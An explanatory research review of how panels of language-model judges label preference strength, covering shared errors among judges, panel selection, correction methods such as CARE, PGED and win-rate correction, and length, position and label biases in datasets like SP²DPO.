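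The number of labels needed depends on how close the candidates are. If two judges differ by three percentage points in accuracy, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of pairs, it takes about 440 labelled pairs for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Labelling that many is a modest expense for a project with 60,000 pairs but hard to justify for a small one. Without labels, a panel is a sensible precaution against picking a poor judge.

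### Newer models and graded labels

Stronger models have since replaced those on Kohli's panel, which included none of the three SP²DPO annotators. But newer models' errors still overlap. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on difficult multiple-choice questions and found an average error correlation of 0.382, close to Kohli's 0.391. These models were answering questions, though, rather than judging answers.

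Chen also found that correlations between pairs of models, even when accurate, can underestimate how often a whole panel fails at once, which voting cannot correct. In a larger group of 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and small open models, all 67 failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while the pairwise correlations predicted only about 2%. The 5.2% comes from only 17 problems, however, and may be inflated by mistakes in the answer key, which would count as failures by every model.

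The other limitation is that Kohli counted votes as right or wrong, while a strength label is a number. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides the closest evidence on graded ratings. It compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Jev, a model that returns probabilities without writing text. On all seven datasets with graded criteria, the four judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For the chatbot answers in HelpSteer2, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people. When Jev was confidently wrong, the other models repeated its answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent.

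These figures don't translate directly into an effective number of votes. As Rao and Callison-Burch point out, noisy human labels or a shared habit of scoring low could also make judges agree more with each other than with people. Two studies report correlations between numerical errors, both higher than Kohli's. Kim, Garg and colleagues had language models rate how well candidates' CVs fitted a job, and the errors of models from different companies typically correlated at about 0.65. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Three annotators would be worth 1.30 votes at a correlation of 0.65, and 1.17 at 0.78.

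Both figures are probably too high for this purpose. The CV study measured every model's error against the same human rating, so any mistake in that rating appears in all the errors and makes them look more alike. In forecasting, the unpredictable part of each outcome has the same effect. Strength labels would have this problem too, because people often disagree about strength. A fair estimate would need several human grades per pair to separate noise in the reference from mistakes the models share. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) extends the comparison with people to a larger set of judges.

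## Choosing and combining judges: the 32-judge study and its alternatives

A panel can choose the right winner and still misjudge how strong the preference is. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A. In the Bradley–Terry model, that share corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If 90% of a panel's judges choose A, their votes imply a difference of 2.2, which is more than five times too large. A unanimous vote implies an infinite difference. When strength means the share of people who would agree, a good panel's votes should therefore split in roughly the same proportions as people's preferences.

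### How many people a panel is worth

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li applied this standard to 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each model labelled 1,000 items from each of the three language-inference datasets that Kohli used, once per item at a temperature of 0. Each item also had 100 human labels, so the team could compare how the models' labels were split with how the humans' labels were split.

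Their main measure converts the panel's error into a number of people. The error on an item is the squared difference between the panel's share and the human share for each label, added up over the labels. A few people drawn at random would also miss the true shares, because small samples rarely match a population exactly. The panel's equivalent size is the number of people whose expected error is the same:

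n = (1 − sum of squared human shares) / panel's squared error

The top and bottom are each averages over all the items. For a single pair on which people split 60–40, the top is 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48, which gives these results:

| Panel's split | Squared error | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 100–0 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 90–10 | 0.18 | 2.7 |
| 80–20 | 0.08 | 6 |
| 70–30 | 0.02 | 24 |

All four panels choose the right winner, but they differ greatly in how well they reproduce the human split.

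A second measure describes how varied the judges' errors are. It compares each pair of judges by how they deviate from the human shares across all the items, which gives a similarity between −1 and 1. The diversity of k judges is then

k / (1 + (k − 1)q)

where q is the average of the squared similarities. This is the formula for the effective number of votes with q in place of the error correlation. A final conversion into people changes the result by only about 1%.

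| Measure | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, with answers simply right or wrong | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
| Equivalent people, by distribution error | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 | 1.49 |
| Equivalent people, by diversity | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 | 2.84 |

The toxicity column comes from a slightly different panel of 32 models, which labelled 1,000 online comments.

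On the inference tasks, all 32 models together reproduced the split among human labels about as well as two to four people chosen at random. Li, Yu and Li estimate that doubling the panel to 64 would make it equivalent to only 0.04 to 0.12 more people. Correcting a general tendency to overuse certain labels wouldn't help much either, because such constant offsets account for 11.3% of the panel's squared error on MNLI, 4.8% on SNLI and 0.1% on AlphaNLI. The rest of the error varies from item to item.

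Requiring each model to give a single label probably explains part of this poor result. Even a model that correctly predicts a 60–40 split among people would give the majority's answer. A panel of 32 such models would be unanimous, and so worth just 1.5 people on that pair. Asking each judge to estimate the human split, or reading the probabilities it assigns to each label, might work better, but the study didn't test either.

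It did test how the number of human labels affects the measurement. When the reference had only five labels per item, the panel's diversity on SNLI appeared to be 4.36 instead of 6.46, because noise in a shared human reference makes judges look more alike.

### Why a more diverse panel can be less accurate

The diversity measure does not reflect whether errors add up or cancel out. Li, Yu and Li illustrate this with two invented panels of four judges. The first panel has two pairs of identical judges, and the errors of one pair are unrelated to those of the other, so two of the six possible pairings have a similarity of 1 and four have a similarity of 0. In the second panel, every pairing has a similarity of 0.5.

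| | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Average squared similarity | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Diversity | 2.00 | 2.29 |
| Squared error | 0.25 | 0.31 |

Squaring shrinks 0.5 to 0.25 but leaves 1 unchanged, so the second panel appears more diverse. But its error is higher, because how much error averaging cancels depends on the unsquared similarities.

A judge can also add diversity by being wrong in an unusual way. Among AlphaNLI panels of the same size, the correlation between diversity and closeness to the human split was only 0.22 to 0.42. After the team adjusted for the size of the members' own errors, it rose to at least 0.94. On MNLI it was at least 0.96 without adjustment. A developer with human labels should therefore measure a panel's error directly instead of relying on its diversity.

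### Replacing strong but redundant judges

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that taking the most accurate models is the best way to build a small panel if their errors are independent, and argues that this method becomes unreliable when their errors overlap.

Li, Yu and Li checked every possible panel of five and of seven judges in their pool, more than 3.5 million for each dataset. In all eight combinations of dataset and panel size, at least one panel beat the panel of the most accurate judges on both majority-vote accuracy and diversity.

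The team found better panels without a full search by starting with the most accurate models, trying swaps of at most two members, and keeping the most diverse panel that was also more accurate than the original. This raised diversity by between 24.8% and 56.0% and accuracy by between 0.10 and 1.10 percentage points. The new panels also reproduced the human split better, with their equivalent number of people rising by between 11.3% and 33.2%.

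A panel of the seven best judges on SNLI included Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max, which ranked first and fourth out of 32. Replacing them with Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which ranked 30th and last, raised the panel's accuracy from 85.9% to 87.0%. The two stronger models had largely made the same mistakes as the other members. Their replacements made more mistakes, but these overlapped less with the rest of the panel's.

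The accuracy gains are less convincing than the diversity gains. The team used human labels to choose the panels and then scored the panels on the same items. A gain of 0.10 points is one item in 1,000, and the best of several thousand candidate panels could easily gain a few items by luck. When the team repeated the search with six of the models replaced and about 1,500 items per task, diversity rose by between 23.5% and 47.8%, but accuracy rose by only 0.03 to 0.26 points.

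Simpler ways to increase diversity had little effect. Nine-judge panels with at most one model per company had a median diversity only about 0.11 higher than random panels on SNLI and AlphaNLI, and no higher on MNLI. Changing the order of the answer options for one judge didn't consistently help either.

None of these tests used preference pairs, but the choice of judges clearly affects those too. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that, in comparisons among four families of open models, panel composition changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel balanced across the families.

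### What each remedy requires

Swapping judges is one of several remedies, which make different demands:

| Remedy | Needs human labels? | Assumes independent errors? | Tested on preference pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping redundant judges | Yes | No | No, on language inference and toxicity |
| Modelling hidden factors | No, but they help to check it | Only after allowing for the factors | Yes, and on scores for single answers |
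| Removing contradictory comparisons | No | Yes, in its mathematical guarantee | Yes, among several answers to a prompt |
| Training a judge on human preferences | Yes, thousands | No | Yes, on where to place an advertisement |
| Correcting an overall win rate | Yes, a small sample | No | Yes |

### Modelling the factors that sway every judge

CARE, the method from Zhao and colleagues, is designed to separate quality from the other factors in judges' scores. It first calculates how closely the scores of each pair of judges move together after allowing for all the other judges. It then splits these relationships into a few direct links between particular judges, such as two versions of the same model, and patterns shared across much of the panel, which it attributes to a small number of hidden factors.

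The method has two versions. CARE-SVD, for graded scores, treats the strongest hidden factor as quality and gives more weight to judges that respond to it. CARE-Tensor, for choices between answers, sorts the judges into three groups and assumes that the groups' scores are related only through quality and the other hidden factors. It uses the way the groups' scores vary together to estimate what scores to expect at each combination of quality and distorting factor, and then the probability that a particular answer is better.

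The choice of version affects accuracy on preference pairs. The table shows the percentage of winners identified correctly on Chatbot Arena and on PKU-SafeRLHF, which labels the better answer and the safer answer separately.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PKU, better answer | PKU, safer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 51.7 | 70.1 | 69.8 |
| Plain average | 55.1 | 72.6 | 71.7 |
| CARE-SVD | 58.0 | 69.1 | 69.0 |
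| CARE-Tensor | 56.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |

CARE-Tensor beat the plain average on all five preference datasets in the study, by 1.3 to 13.1 points. CARE-SVD scored below even a majority vote on three of them, so choosing the wrong version could be worse than applying no correction.

Zhao and colleagues also examined what the hidden factors represent. On peer reviews of scientific papers, one factor had a correlation of 0.49 with review length. On the PKU safety pairs, length was again the property most closely related to the hidden factor, but the correlation was only 0.12. Neither correlation proves that the judges were biased, because a longer review may be more useful.

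A test with edited answers is more direct. Adding emojis and formatting to an answer moved the judges' plain average by 0.51 points on a ten-point scale, and CARE-SVD's combined score by 0.38. Adding a fake citation moved them by 0.33 and 0.23. CARE-SVD removed only about 25% of the first effect and 30% of the second.

CARE-Tensor was sometimes much better than the majority of judges at rejecting answers with no content. When the whole answer was "Thought process:", the majority marked it as correct in 67.4% of cases, while CARE-Tensor never did. But when the answer was the single word "Solution", CARE-Tensor accepted it in 37.1% of cases, compared with 55.8% for the majority. These mistakes were unusually bad because the judges in this test had been given the true answer.

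### Removing contradictions between comparisons

If the answers have a true order, a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A must have made at least one mistake. In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found such cycles even with GPT-4o, a strong judge. When it compared ten answers to each question, its choices contained a cycle for 64% of programming problems and 38% of mathematics problems.

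Their method, PGED, adds up the judges' votes for every pair of answers, then looks for the ranking that overrules the fewest votes. Suppose three judges all prefer A to B and B to C, but two of them prefer C to A. The ranking A, B, C overrules two votes. The rankings B, C, A and C, A, B each overrule four, so the method puts A first. Finding the best ranking takes too long when there are many answers, so PGED uses a faster approximation.

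The main experiment used three small judges to choose the best of ten answers that Qwen2-72B had written. The table shows average scores on five benchmarks covering programming, mathematics and general assistance.

| Judge | Original comparisons | After removing contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 52.04 | 53.33 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.73 | 53.61 |
| Qwen2-7B | 52.25 | 53.54 |
| Qwen2-72B | 53.07 | 55.02 |
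| The three small judges combined | 54.87 | 56.98 |

The three small judges beat Qwen2-72B by 3.91 points when PGED removed contradictions only from their judgments. Their lead fell to 1.96 points when it also removed contradictions from the larger judge's judgments. A majority vote of the small judges scored 53.73, so most of PGED's advantage over voting came from removing contradictions.

Hu and colleagues also used PGED to select training data. A model wrote eight answers to each of 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, and the three small judges chose which one to train on. The resulting model won 53.50% of comparisons with its untrained version on AlpacaEval, while a model trained on the longest answers won 49.99%. On three other sets of prompts, the difference was only 1.6 to 1.9 points.

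PGED can't help with a dataset such as the one for SP²DPO, because a cycle needs at least three answers. A developer would have to apply it earlier, when a prompt still has several candidate answers. It might also suit the comparisons between preferences that Chittepu and colleagues collected. If an annotator labels preference 1 stronger than preference 2, 2 stronger than 3, and 3 stronger than 1, at least one of those labels must be wrong.

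However, a judge can be consistent and still be inaccurate. A judge that always prefers the longer answer never contradicts itself, so PGED would have nothing to remove. The proof that PGED recovers the true order assumes that each judge makes its mistakes independently and is right more often than wrong on every pair.

### Training a judge on human preferences

When several judges make the same mistake, another model can learn from human labels to avoid it. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on preference pairs whose answers differed only in the position of an advertisement. Human annotators compared the two versions on six questions, including which read more naturally and which they preferred overall, and could call a tie.

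The team compared eight untrained judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a small model, Qwen3-8B, before and after DPO training on these labels. The test conversations were not in the training data. The table shows the percentage of the time each judge matched the human answer.

| Judge | Ad marked as sponsored | Ad not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight untrained judges | 48.14 | 50.32 |
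| Majority vote of the eight | 47.87 | 50.43 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.25 | 36.52 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 50.54 | 55.76 |

Voting was barely better than the best single judge, at least partly because the judges shared a preference that people didn't have. When the ad was unmarked, people most liked it late in the answer but before the end, while seven of the eight judges preferred it at the very end.

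The trained judge's largest advantage was in recognising ties. On unmarked ads, it identified 52.5% of the cases in which people called a tie, while GPT-5.4 identified 3.3%. When people chose a version, GPT-5.4 agreed with them slightly more often than the trained judge. The gain on ties still matters for strength labels, because a tie is a preference of zero strength, and an annotator that rarely recognises ties will overstate small differences.

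Training required thousands of human judgements for each type of ad, and there is no evidence that a model trained on ad placement would judge other preferences better. The method is most practical for a developer who needs to label a lot of one kind of data.

### Correcting a judge with a small human-labelled sample

A cheaper option is to leave the judge unchanged and use human labels to estimate how often it errs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

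corrected win rate = (raw win rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is the probability that the judge chooses the new model's answer when people prefer it, and q₀ is the probability that it chooses the other answer when people prefer that one. Suppose a judge gives a new model a win rate of 62%, and the human-labelled sample gives estimates of 0.9 for q₁ and 0.7 for q₀. The corrected win rate is 0.32/0.6, or about 53%. The judge exaggerated a small lead because it favoured the new model.

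The team tested the correction on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving six older models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human labels for a random 10% of the pairs. The correction brought the bias, averaged over 100 random samples, close to zero for all six models. But the 95% confidence intervals for the corrected figures were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, because errors in estimating q₀ and q₁ add to the uncertainty.

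A developer who can get human labels for a sample could also ignore the judge and calculate the win rate from those labels alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculated that if q₀ and q₁ are equal and the human sample is large, both must exceed about 0.85 for the corrected estimate to have a lower variance than the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough. On AlpacaEval, where the comparisons were easier, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

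The correction doesn't require judges' errors to be independent, so a developer could treat a whole panel's vote as a single judge. But the judge's error rates must be the same in the human-labelled sample as in the rest of the data. The correction also applies only to aggregate figures. A corrected win rate of 53% doesn't show which of the judge's choices were wrong, so it can't be used to fix individual training labels.

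An extension covers graded labels by estimating how often the judge gives each grade to items of each true grade. Lee, Zeng and colleagues simulated a six-point scale with a judge that avoided the extremes. The judge put about 312 of 1,000 items in one middle grade that should have had 250, and the correction reduced the count to about 265. But the correction also raised the standard error from 2.4 to 11.8 items, and rare grades may need many extra human labels.

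Other methods use a small sample of human labels to adjust the scores of individual items. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) matches a judge's scores to human scores by percentile. If a 9 from the judge is higher than 80% of its scores, and a 7 from humans is higher than 80% of theirs, the method converts the 9 into a 7. *DIAL* (2026) combines several judges' comparisons with a limited number of human comparisons, which it uses to estimate a few adjustments instead of a separate score for every item.

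Matching positions would help with an annotator that rates every preference gap too high, but it can't change the order of that annotator's ratings. If the annotator rates a difference in tone above a dangerous factual error, the adjusted ratings will still be in the wrong order. Fixing this requires information about what misled the annotator. For example, Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest that future work could estimate error rates separately for short and long answers, which would need enough human labels in each group.

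## Length and order: biases that judge models share

Length is the best-known feature that can mislead a whole panel at once. Verbosity bias is a judge's tendency to favour longer answers more than their quality warrants. Longer answers are often better, because they can cover more of the question or explain steps that shorter ones skip, so a correlation between length and winning doesn't prove a bias. A test for verbosity bias has to lengthen answers without adding anything useful.

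### Padded lists and length-controlled win rates

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, ran an early test of whether judge models prefer longer answers. They took 23 answers to MT-Bench questions that contained numbered lists, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased items in front of the originals, so that a list of five items became a list of ten that made each point twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 preferred it in two (8.7%). All three correctly called a tie when the two answers were identical.

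Longer answers soon became a way to climb leaderboards. AlpacaEval randomised the order of the two answers but originally did not adjust for their length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo for as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own standard answers rose to 64.3%. Asking it to be concise lowered the win rate to 22.9%.

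Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model beats baseline) = σ(model term + φ · tanh(d / s) + instruction term)

- The model term is a single number for how good the model is compared with the baseline.
- d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of this difference. The fitted number φ shows how strongly the verdicts follow length. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length matters less.
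- The instruction term allows for the fact that the baseline finds some prompts harder than others.

After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set d to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 prompts to get the length-controlled win rate. For example, if the model and instruction terms are both 0 and φ is 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's has a 68% chance of winning, and an answer two standard deviations longer has a 72% chance. Setting d to zero changes both chances to 50%.

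The table shows how win rates changed, in per cent, when Dubois and colleagues asked models for concise or detailed answers.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

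The gap between the concise and detailed results shrank from 41.4 points to 9.7 for GPT-4 Turbo, but only from 15.2 to 12.1 for Claude 2.1. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since an instruction to be brief can also remove useful content. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although this improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

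The method corrects a system's average but doesn't identify which verdicts were decided by length. A developer could adapt it to strength labels by estimating how much the ratings rise with the winner's extra length and subtracting that amount. But a regression on ratings alone would count useful detail as bias. Suppose model annotators rate the gap 0.12 higher when the winner is one standard deviation longer, while human grades for the same pairs, converted to the same scale, rise by 0.08. Only the remaining 0.04 is a candidate for removal, assuming that people don't overvalue length themselves.

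### Are current judges still biased towards length?

Results for newer judges vary widely, largely because studies measure different things. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on MT-Bench. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. They conclude that verbosity bias is small, at least under the single set of instructions they used. But if longer answers tend to be better, an unbiased judge should show a positive correlation. A value near zero could also mean that a penalty for length cancels the credit for useful detail.

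*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found a much stronger association. Four models summarised 200 newspaper articles on science, and four judges compared the summaries. One judge was GPT-5-mini, which also labelled pairs for SP²DPO. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons, even though it was typically only 13 or 14 words longer.

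The extra words in the longer summaries could have contained another fact, so Zarei and colleagues had the summarisers use a word counter and redraft until each summary was close to a tenth of its article's length. The average difference between winner and loser fell to about one word, and the longer summary won 57% of the time. Length, or the content that came with it, explained much of the original advantage. This method works only during answer generation, so it can't correct a finished dataset like UltraFeedback.

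Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, separated padding from completeness more directly. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so an unbiased judge should have called a tie. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a truncated copy of the longer one and lacked some of its content. The bias score below is the share of expanded pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

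| Judge | Bias towards expanded answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

All five judges preferred the complete answer to the truncated one in at least 88% of cases, so they could detect missing content. Three also rewarded padding. Soumik reads Claude's score as a preference for concise answers, but with only 50 pairs the standard error can be as large as 0.14, so the true value may be zero.

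The five judges' scores average +0.18, so a mixed panel would be less biased than most of its members, but a panel of Llama and the two Gemini models would still have a bias of +0.36. Formatting is a worse problem for a panel. When the content was the same and only one version used markdown (headings, bold text and lists), all five judges leaned towards the formatted version, by 0.10 to 0.76, with an average of 0.53. On 30 of these pairs, two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

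Simple padding biases stronger judges less. Yang and colleagues added a fixed, uninformative string to answers and measured a bias of 0.547 for the small Qwen3-1.7B but about 0.13 for MiniMax's models.

Some recent models seem to be overcorrected and biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised correct answers for being wordy. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, padded the better of two answers and checked whether judges changed their verdicts. They counted a judge as biased only if padding clearly changed at least five more verdicts per hundred than repeating the same prompt did. All five of their 2026 judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, met this standard. A judge that rewards length would have kept preferring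 the padded answer, so these judges were presumably penalising length.

That is not clearly an error. In this test, both answers to each question were correct and complete, and one was better only because it was clearer and more coherent. Padding may have made that answer the less clear of the two, in which case switching to the other was reasonable. A stricter test would add the same padding to an answer that was better because it was correct.

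The old bias toward longer answers has therefore shrunk or reversed in many strong judges, but some widely used ones still have it. Penalizing length can distort strength labels as much as rewarding it, because a penalty makes the gap between two answers too small when the longer one is better and too large when the shorter one is.

### Does telling an annotator to ignore length work?

Telling a judge model to ignore length doesn't guarantee that length has no effect. The standard judging prompt from Zheng and colleagues contained the sentence "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation," but Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 failed the padded-list test almost every time. Lukassen and colleagues also told all their judges to ignore length, and padding still changed the verdicts of the newest ones.

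The instruction might still help. Neither experiment ran the same judge on the same pairs without it, so neither measured its effect. He and colleagues report no such test for SP²DPO either. Their stored ratings allow a rough comparison, because the utility-focused prompt lacks the explicit rule. If the rule works, ratings under that prompt should depend more on the winner's extra length. But the three prompts differ in many other ways, so the comparison couldn't isolate the rule's effect.

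A clean experiment would delete the rule from one prompt and change nothing else. With 2,000 pairs and three annotators, the two versions would need 12,000 calls, about 2% of the number SP²DPO used. The pairs should include some with known padding and some in which the longer answer adds a necessary fact.

The second kind matters because SP²DPO's full rule ("Ignore verbosity as a positive signal. Penalize fluff.") lowers the value of length without also warning against underrating detailed answers. The rule was a sensible precaution against the judges of 2023, but it could make the labels worse if the annotator already dislikes long answers.

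### Position bias and how swapping removes it

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. The usual test is to show the judge the same two answers in both orders. A biased judge may choose the same position both times instead of keeping to the same answer, as an unbiased judge would.

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked judges to compare the two answers in both orders. Claude-v1 picked the answer shown first both times in 75.0% of cases, partly because it favoured whichever answer was labelled "Assistant A". After the team renamed the assistants, it picked the answer shown first both times in 11.2% of cases and the answer shown second both times in 28.7%.

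For a strength label, the two orders provide more than a check on the winner. Suppose an annotator rates the winner's advantage at +0.6 when the winner comes first and +0.2 when it comes second. If the order adds a fixed amount to whichever answer is first, then

rating with the winner first = gap + order effect

rating with the winner second = gap − order effect

The gap is half the sum of the two ratings, 0.4, and the order effect is half their difference, 0.2. Each order gives one noisy rating, so the estimate for a single pair is rough, but the average order effect over many pairs can be estimated precisely.

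In this example the same answer wins both times, so the judge would look consistent in a study that counts only reversed verdicts, although the rating was three times as high in one order as in the other. The verdict reverses only when the gap is smaller than the order effect, for instance when a gap of 0.1 becomes +0.3 in one order and −0.1 in the other. The order effect can be just as large for pairs that are not close, but there it changes the strength label instead of the winner, so position bias seems to affect mainly close pairs when only reversals are counted.

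A developer can use the two orders in several ways. Zheng and colleagues declare a tie when the verdicts conflict, which is cautious but turns a small real preference into no preference. Discarding the pair also loses that preference, and disproportionately removes close pairs. Averaging the two ratings keeps the information and cancels the order effect for each pair, but requires a second call.

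An alternative that takes less compute is to show each pair once, in a random order. This turns the bias into variance. The order effects cancel over the dataset, which is good enough for comparing two systems over thousands of prompts. But each pair's label is still too high or too low by the full order effect, which is 0.2 in the example above.

Averaging scores across the two orders requires a scale that allows a preference for either response. SP²DPO's magnitude runs from 0 to 1, so an annotator that slightly preferred the loser in one order would have to answer 0 instead of −0.1. If it answered 0.3 in the other order, the average would be 0.15, which overstates the true gap of 0.1.

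### How often order changes the verdict

The table shows how often judges changed their verdict, or kept choosing the same place, when researchers swapped the answers.

| Study | Pairs compared | Affected by the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Two GPT-3.5 answers to the same question | GPT-4 35%, GPT-3.5 51%, Claude-v1 75% |
| Yang and colleagues | Pairs with a deliberately misleading answer | Qwen3-1.7B 32%, MiniMax models 12–15% |
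| Zarei and colleagues | Summaries of similar length, with no option to call a tie | 24–53% |
| Ai and colleagues | The same answer with an advertisement in different places | 31% on average, 24% at best |

Ai and colleagues used frontier models from 2025 and 2026, so newer judges can still show position bias when the answers are nearly the same. They do much better when the answers differ more clearly. Lukassen and colleagues tested five 2026 judges on pairs from public preference datasets, in which one answer was already marked as better, and found no position bias in any of them.

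The size and direction of a model's order bias can vary from test to test. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which compared summaries, swapping their order changed Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 cases. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. In the MT-Bench test by Norman and colleagues, the same model's share of choices for the first answer was only 4.1 percentage points from an even split.

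Zarei and colleagues traced part of this variation to the layout of the prompt. Three of the four judges leaned towards the first summary when the article came before the two summaries, and all four leaned towards the second when it came after them. In all but one case, then, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. Because the direction of the bias depended mostly on the layout, a correction measured under one template may be wrong for another.

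They also tried to make the judges more consistent by letting them rate two summaries as equal and asking them to reflect on each criterion first. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. Some of that gain is automatic, because a judge that rates the summaries as equal in both orders counts as consistent even if one summary is better.

Tests with identical answers can miss position bias. Soumik reports that the bias is negligible in current judges, with scores of at most 0.04, but measured it on pairs of identical answers. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on both identical and different pairs of UltraFeedback answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B called a tie on 95.8% and 99.6% of identical pairs, respectively. When the answers differed, both had an order effect of 0.33 points in favour of the second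 answer, on a scale from −2 to +2. A third judge, Nemotron 3 Nano, had an effect of 0.89 points in favour of the first.

The same study shows that a fixed order can bias training data. Gondara and colleagues compared every pair of answers to each prompt, always showing the one listed earlier first. The listing order had almost nothing to do with quality, so when a prompt had four answers, each position should have supplied the best answer about 25% of the time. DeepSeek picked the last answer in 44.6% of cases, and Nemotron picked the first in 67.5%.

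Repeating a call doesn't reveal order bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would give the same result every time. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical judgments on repeated runs, with reliability above 0.95. Yet they chose the first answer at rates 12.5 and 19.2 percentage points away from an even split, respectively.

On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, Soumik found that judging each pair in both orders raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human labels by 4.7 points. Adding step-by-step reasoning and a list of criteria brought the gain to 7.5 points for Gemini and 11.5 for Claude Sonnet 4. Part of the gain may come from matching ties, since the swap produces a tie whenever the two verdicts conflict and MT-Bench's human labels include many ties.

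### SP²DPO shows the winner first and names it

Every SP²DPO call shows the winner first, under a heading that names it as the preferred answer. If the pattern that Zarei and colleagues found for summaries holds for preference pairs, GPT-5-mini favours the first place, because it is next to the user's prompt. A rating can therefore contain two additional errors:

rating = true gap + order effect + label effect + other errors

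Length and order can bias all nine calls. Averaging over annotators leaves the mean of each bias, which may be small. The three order effects that Gondara and colleagues measured average only 0.08 points towards the response shown first, because Nemotron's bias offsets the other two. But the models in another panel might all be biased in the same direction. Adding more wordings or models does not remove the part of a bias that all the calls share. Agreement among the annotators would not reveal it either, as with the shared mistakes that Kohli measured.

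The label effect is even less likely to cancel, because the heading points every annotator towards the same answer. None of the published SP²DPO experiments measures it, but several studies have tested similar hints. The closest match is *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), in which judges compared two summaries by the same language model. When one summary was labelled as a language model's work and the other as an older method's, between 29% and 51% of the probability moved towards the verdict the labels implied, depending on the judge. Prompting the judges to reason first increased the shift, up to 71%. SP²DPO's heading is a more direct hint than these labels, because it states which answer is better rather than who wrote it.

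False claims about what most people prefer can sway judge models. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) told judges, falsely, that a majority favoured the wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest reasoning model in the test, became much less accurate. Its written reasoning often began with an independent assessment, then gradually shifted towards the supposed majority view.

Newer models are less affected by this. Lukassen and colleagues told five 2026 judges that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse answer, and this biased none of them. The result is encouraging, but SP²DPO used older annotators, and its label is harder to ignore. A sentence about popular opinion is obviously irrelevant to the task, whereas SP²DPO's annotators have to rate the winner's advantage over the loser, so the label is part of the question.

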